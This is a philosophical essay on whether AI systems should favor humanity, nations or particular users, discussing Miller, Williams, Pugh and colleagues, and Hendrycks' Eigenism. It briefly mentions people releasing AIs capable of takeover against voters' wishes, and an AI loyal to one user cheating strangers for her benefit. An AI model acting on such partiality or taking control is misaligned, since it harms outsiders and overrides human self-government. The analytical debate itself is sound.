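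Even a united humanity might find it hard to instruct an AI much cleverer than itself. In *What Would It Look Like to Align Humans with Ants?*, Conitzer imagines people who serve ants as a superintelligent AI might serve people. In one story they build bridges for the ants and kill anteaters, but they never study disease, which ants know nothing about, and the colonies die out. In another, a council of humans debates what ants would want if they understood space travel. The council long ago gave up asking the ants, who cannot follow the question, so the humans now make the decisions themselves.

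If the AI were a member instead, it would have duties of its own. Hendrycks expects AIs to join human communities through particular roles, lasting relationships and local histories, and he would restrict their autonomy until they have done so. On Miller's account, an AI would also have to think of itself as belonging, and the people around it would have to agree. Knowing the culture would not be enough, just as a historian in Seoul would not become Danish by knowing more about Denmark than most Danes do.

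But members all have the same claims on one another. If the Turkish welder becomes a Dane, he does not acquire a duty to put people of Danish descent before himself. Likewise, a community that admitted conscious machines would no longer be humanity, and its human members would have special duties to the machines too. A machine that belonged might have reason to favor people over foxes, or over an unknown new machine outside the community, but membership would give it no reason to favor people over the other machines that belonged.

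A tool has no duties, so its makers and users have to justify what it does. If a hospital's software puts Danish citizens at the top of a waiting list, the justification doesn't depend on whether the software is Danish. It is natural to think of an AI that has no experiences in the same way, and such an AI wouldn't have to belong to the human community to favor humanity. But its makers would still need a reason to build it that way. If humanity is an ethical community, engineers in California may owe it to the nurse in Lagos to build AI that gives her interests extra weight, and she has a complaint if they don't. If human beings are merely permitted to favor one another, the engineers may build such an AI, but she cannot complain if they build an impartial one.

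| The AI's position | Whose duty it is | What humanity has to be |
|---|---|---|
| Official | Human beings' duty, which the AI carries out | An ethical community that can appoint and instruct someone to act for it |
| Member | The AI's own | A community of shared culture and history that beings of other kinds can join |
| Tool | The makers' and users' | An ethical community, if they are to have a duty to favor humans; for a permission, a group whose members may favor one another |

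### AIs loyal to nations

Humanity has a weak common identity, a thin public culture and little self-government. If nations meet Miller's conditions and humanity does not, his argument supports an AI that serves Denmark more strongly than it supports one that serves everybody. Denmark has a state that can appoint the AI and a public culture that specifies what Danes owe one another. In the vaccine case, this AI would give lives in Denmark whatever extra weight the Danish government is permitted to give them.

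Some governments already want AI with a national character. In *Canada's National Artificial Intelligence Strategy* (2026), the Government of Canada says it wants AI to "work for all Canadians", promote their culture and reflect their shared values, using infrastructure over which Canadians have a meaningful degree of control. A government can want AI to serve Canadians without wanting it to count a Canadian's interests for more than a Haitian's. For example, the strategy describes an application that a heart specialist in Halifax built to diagnose murmurs in newborns, which takes nothing from newborns in Haiti. Partiality becomes an issue when the AI has to distribute something scarce.

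The strategy is meant for the Québécois as much as for other Canadians, and the government consulted First Nations, Métis and Inuit leaders about it. An AI that served all these people equally would be loyal to a body of citizens, which fits Mason's defense of citizenship better than Miller's defense of nationality.

The law firm Lidings explains in *Artificial Intelligence Draft Law Passed by the State Duma* that a law passed by Russia's lower house creates official categories of "sovereign" and "national" AI models, whose developers can get state support. To qualify, both kinds of model must come from Russian companies, run in Russian data centers and comply with "traditional Russian spiritual and moral values". If officials decide what these values are without the open debate that Miller requires, the AI will be loyal to the government's version of the nation and will become another institution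 opposed to Russians who dispute that version.

A national AI can have a more modest purpose than favoring its nation's people over others. The OECD's *National Large Language Model* (2026) describes Ukraine's planned language model, which is meant to make up for the small amount of Ukrainian in existing systems.

Many countries could not build an AI of their own, and even Canada relies on foreign companies for much of its computing. If each AI were loyal to the nation that made it, the nurse in Lagos would get her advice from an AI loyal to another country. Scheffler's distributive objection would also apply, because the richest nations would have the most capable AIs working for them.

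AIs loyal to different nations could also harm the people they serve. Suppose Arden and Corra share a fishing ground and each has an AI that sets its catch. Taking extra fish gains a country 10 million dollars and costs the other 20 million. An AI that gives its own people triple weight counts a gain of 30 against a loss of 20, so it takes the extra fish. If both AIs do this, each country ends up 10 million dollars worse off. An AI that gave equal weight to everyone in the two countries would not take the extra fish. Miller might forbid the extra catch too, since he thinks nations must treat each other fairly in using the environment. The example gives a reason to want an AI with wider loyalties, but that reason does not depend on Ardeners and Corrans forming a community.

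### Bernard Williams and the alien visitors

Some philosophers defend favoring human beings without claiming that humanity resembles a nation. Williams (2008) argues in *The Human Prejudice* that human beings are important to us, and that we can act on this without claiming that they matter more than other creatures in an absolute sense. He denies that human beings have any importance to the universe, because he thinks there is no cosmic point of view from which anything could be important or unimportant.

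When people hear that human beings are trapped in a burning building, they do whatever they can to rescue them, without first asking how intelligent the victims are. Williams thought that "it's a human being" is reason enough in such a case. But racists asked to justify themselves have usually had to add something, such as a false claim about intelligence. Williams admitted that this difference does not prove that favoring humans is not a prejudice.

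Critics such as Peter Singer would use personhood as the criterion instead of being human. Personhood consists of capacities like self-awareness and rationality, and these critics would judge each creature by whether it has them. Williams asked why these capacities should count if being human does not. If they count because we value them, then being human should count too, since we also value that. If they count because the world is simply better for containing them, the answer again relies on the cosmic point of view.

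Many utilitarians appeal instead to an ideal observer who takes in everyone's suffering equally. Williams replied that anyone who really took in all the suffering in the world, even for a few seconds, would want to destroy the planet. His reply seems to overlook that most utilitarians would have the observer take in all the happiness too.

Williams then imagined benevolent, reasonable aliens arriving with long experience of running peaceful societies. They have found that too much loyalty to one's own species or culture is destabilizing, so they propose to rid us, painlessly, of our prejudices and some of our cultural peculiarities. Some people would collaborate, and others would resist in the name of humanity. Williams compared the resisters to an ethnic group defending its identity against absorption by another. He concluded that loyalty to one's species is an ethical idea we already have,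 though we rarely need to spell it out, because no other creature on earth can appeal to its own species in reply. If the aliens decided that the universe would be better without us, people who had given up this loyalty might agree, and Williams thought the only question left would then be "Which side are you on?"

An AI is more like the aliens than like the humans who resist them. Williams's reason for favoring human beings is that they matter to us. Since the AI is not one of us, his argument gives it no reason of its own to take our side, though it may give people a reason to build AI that does. But Williams distinguished animals, which can never ask us to justify ourselves, from visitors who can. He thought that considering only how we should treat the visitors would be an ethical mistake, and probably an imprudent one. The same would be true of conscious machines that could argue with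 us.

The resisters may not need loyalty to their species as a reason to resist. If a committee of very wise humans set out to remove everyone else's cultural peculiarities, people would resist for much the same reason, which is that nobody gave the committee the right to do it. So the alien case supports a claim to self-rule at least as well as it supports partiality.

Grau (2016), in *A Sensible Speciesism?*, defends Williams on narrower grounds. He argues that someone who values rationality but not humanity has no firmer foundation for her values than Williams has for his. Grau finds the case against factory farming completely convincing, and he thinks an animal could sometimes have a moral status as high as a human being's, or higher. He claims only that being human can count for something. He does not try to say how much, which someone would have to do to justify an AI that favors humanity.

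### The human and the extra-terrestrial

The burning building case shows that people will rescue human beings, but the rescuers do not have to choose between a human being and a non-human. Pugh, Kahane and Savulescu (2016) add that choice in *Partiality for Humanity and Enhancement*. In their first case, a permanently unconscious human being is in one room of the building and a benevolent extra-terrestrial with all the capacities of a person is in another, and there is time to save only one. They think we must save the extra-terrestrial, and that we would do so because of its value as a person, not out of partiality.

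In their second case, the human being is also conscious and a person, and they find it plausible that we may save the human being. Since the two victims have equally valuable capacities, the reason must lie in a relationship between the rescuer and the human.

To explain this relationship, they borrow from the defense of partiality toward fellow nationals. Like Miller, they hold that a reason for partiality must come from an attachment that is valuable in itself, and like Hurka, they look for that value in shared history. Humans share some biological history with chimpanzees, but only humans took part in the period when people developed and used the capacities that distinguish them from other animals. On this view, belonging to a biological species does not matter by itself. The theory requires less of humanity than Miller's, since human beings do not need a homeland, a government or any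 commitment to one another.

Pugh and colleagues' theory also supports much less favoritism, because they think partiality for humanity matters only once we have met our stronger duties to persons of every kind. They accept that someone may save his brother from drowning instead of two strangers. But if duties to persons always come first, he would have to save two extra-terrestrials instead of one human stranger. An AI that followed this theory would favor humans only when everything else was equal.

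Their own subject is whether people should use technology to alter human nature. They conclude that partiality for humanity can at most set limits on such changes. It does not count against extending people's lives, for example, because a longer life preserves much of what we value in being human.

They concede that their account needs further defense, and that without it, partiality for humanity may be a prejudice like racism. One way to test this is to imagine an extra-terrestrial who arrived in Manchester as an infant, grew up in a human family and has worked for 30 years as a nurse. If a rescuer should still prefer a human stranger to her, his only reason seems to be species. If he should not, her claim rests on the life she has shared with people, and partiality for humanity need not be a prejudice. But conscious machines could then acquire the same claim by living and working with people.

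### Weighting wellbeing by connection

Hendrycks bases partiality on information. On his theory, called Eigenism, an agent should add up everyone's wellbeing, multiplying each being's wellbeing by its connectedness to the agent:

S = c₁w₁ + c₂w₂ + c₃w₃ + …

Here w is how well a being is doing and c is the share of the agent's "pattern" that the being carries. The pattern is the agent's identity understood as information, including its memories, values and relationships. In the simplest version of the theory, everyone who carries a piece of information gets an equal share of the credit for it, so private memories that two beings share connect them far more than common knowledge does.

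Suppose an AI has worked with an architect named Ana for ten years, and its pattern consists of 100 units of information.

| Information | Units | Who carries it | Units credited to each |
|---|---|---|---|
| The AI's own memories | 60 | The AI | 60 |
| Memories of its work with Ana | 20 | The AI and Ana | 10 |
| General knowledge | 20 | The AI, Ana and 999,998 strangers | 0.00002 |

If the AI is conscious, its connectedness to itself is about 0.7. Its connectedness to Ana is about 0.1, and to each stranger 0.0000002, so helping Ana counts for as much as giving the same help to 500,000 strangers. But the strangers' combined weight is 0.2, so a policy that helped all of them could outweigh an equal loss to Ana.

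Hendrycks calls the deliberate building of such ties "identity engineering". An AI that carries years of private history with someone would lose part of itself by losing that person. He therefore counts personalization and privacy as safety features, and worries about large general-purpose systems that have no close tie to any of their users. He expects that if many AIs were each attached to different people, they would join in defending humanity, because an attack on people would threaten all of the AIs.

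An AI could be loyal to Ana without being loyal to humanity. If it could help her gain one unit of wellbeing by cheating 1,000 strangers out of one unit each, it would count her gain as 0.1 and their loss as 0.0002. Hendrycks relies on laws, social norms and the value of a good reputation to prevent such cheating. Miller's condition about injustice would exclude a partnership formed to cheat people, but the formula has no such condition, so two racketeers with 30 years of shared secrets would count as very closely connected.

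The formula also does not favor humans over machines. If nine million other conscious machines had the same general knowledge, each stranger's share would fall to a tenth of its previous size. The human strangers would then have a combined weight of 0.02, and the machines would have 0.18.

Hendrycks's estimates for a typical person lead to similar results. He gives a sentient AI companion a connectedness of 0.07, more than a best friend, and all the strangers on earth together about 0.007. A benefit to the companion would therefore matter about ten times as much as giving the same benefit to every stranger alive. A stranger from the person's own culture counts about 12 times as much as a foreigner, well above the weight of three that would justify keeping the vaccine at home. A foreigner counts about 6,700 times as much as a chicken or a fish. Hendrycks describes these numbers as illustrative,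 but they suggest that people would devote themselves to their families and AI companions and do little for humanity as a whole.

The philosopher Matthew Adelstein, in *Dan Hendrycks' Moral Theory Is Very Implausible* (2026), objects that similarity has no moral importance in itself. If two strangers are alike except that one shares Adelstein's favorite color, Eigenism gives him slightly more reason to help that one. Hendrycks could answer that such a common trait counts for almost nothing, but Adelstein thinks it should count for nothing at all. He also calculates that on Hendrycks's figures, a person matters about 360 billion times as much to himself as a foreign stranger does (the ratio in Hendrycks's table is about 900 billion), and he doubts that enjoying one meal is more important than feeding everyone in India.

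He also objects that, on this view, identical copies divide the credit between them, so making a million more copies of a man being tortured would hardly make things worse. That would be a terrible principle to build into AIs, which are easy to copy.

Adelstein also thinks that Eigenism is egoism in disguise. Under Eigenism, a man should help his wife because part of his own pattern is in her, but Adelstein thinks he should help her for her own sake. The example of Ana supports him. If the AI passed its memories of their work to 18 other conscious machines, there would be 20 carriers instead of two, and Ana's connectedness would fall from 0.1 to 0.01. But she would have done nothing to deserve less concern, just as friends do not owe each other less when other people hear their stories.

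### Happier machines

*Suicidal Compassion* (AI Frontiers, September 2026) argues against treating the interests of all species impartially. It criticizes total utilitarianism, the view that we should maximize the sum of wellbeing, whoever has it. If AIs became sentient and got more wellbeing than people from the same electricity and land, this view would require giving those resources to the AIs, even if that left people with nothing. The essay says such views are much more common in AI companies than among the public, and warns that if voters chose to keep humans in control, some utilitarians might release AIs capable of taking over. It recommends Eigenism as closer to ordinary morality, and accepts that people could give AIs some moral consideration without letting them replace us.

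The sort of partiality that liberal nationalists defend would not prevent the outcome they fear. Suppose a unit of electricity produces one unit of wellbeing for a person and ten for a machine. An AI that gave human wellbeing 1.1 times the weight of machine wellbeing, or even three times, would still give the electricity to the machine. To give it to the person, the AI would need a weight above ten, or above a thousand if machines became a hundred times better at turning electricity into wellbeing.

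Rights would protect people better. A hospital should treat its patients impartially, but it may not kill one of them to make room for two who would be happier. Likewise, an AI could take a machine's pain as seriously as a person's and still refuse to kill people or take their homes. Pugh and colleagues discuss the view of the political philosopher G. A. Cohen, who thought we should often keep something valuable even when we could replace it with something better. A family might keep an old dining table, for example, because of the conversations they have had around it. On this view, we can also have reason to preserve humanity without thinking it better than whatever might replace it.

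Rights do not determine who should get the electricity from a new power station that nobody has a prior claim to. If machines could get much more wellbeing from it than people could, an AI that maximized total wellbeing would give them nearly all of it. An AI could avoid this by giving each being a fair share instead of maximizing the total. But if there were a trillion conscious machines, equal shares would still leave people with less than one percent of the electricity, so the concern raised in the essay partly remains.

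### Animals and machines left outside

Miller excludes groups that are unjust by their nature, so someone might argue that humanity's treatment of animals rules it out. People confine billions of farm animals in conditions that many philosophers consider indefensible. But they did not form a community to do this, and they could stop and still be a community, so humanity is in this respect more like a nation with a terrible record than like a criminal gang. A critic could also object that humanity reserves most of the earth for itself, but this objection, like the same one made against nations, may assume what it is meant to prove.

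An AI that favored humanity could still act unjustly in particular cases. Miller does not allow partiality to justify violating outsiders' basic rights. If pigs have a right not to spend their lives in crates, the AI may not design the crates, even to make pork cheaper. It could still give a scarce antibiotic to a child instead of a dog. Williams, who defended species loyalty, also thought that human beings will always act as trustees for other animals. On that view, people may delegate work to an AI but may not direct it to wrong the animals in their care.

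Conscious machines would pose a harder problem, because people might draw the boundary of the community in order to exclude them. In 1954, white Mississippians began to form Citizens' Councils to resist school desegregation. These councils would lose their purpose without segregation, whereas a Mississippi town could give it up and still be a town. Humanity is now like the town, but it would become more like a council if machines did most of the world's work and people insisted on a community of humans so that the machines could never claim wages or votes. Walzer's complaint about the treatment of guest workers would then apply to humanity's treatment of the machines.

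The AI itself might be one of the outsiders. If it is conscious and favors humanity, it must give its own interests less weight than a human's equal interests. Some people devote their lives to others, but they can usually change their minds, while an AI's makers would have chosen its loyalties before it existed. In one of Conitzer's stories, a man cares far more about killing an anteater than about his own safety, and feels deeply satisfied afterward. Many readers will feel that somebody has wronged this man, even though he has no complaint, but Conitzer does not use the story to argue that machines should be free. A machine without experiences could not be wronged in this way, but there is no conclusive evidence yet about whether any AI has experiences.
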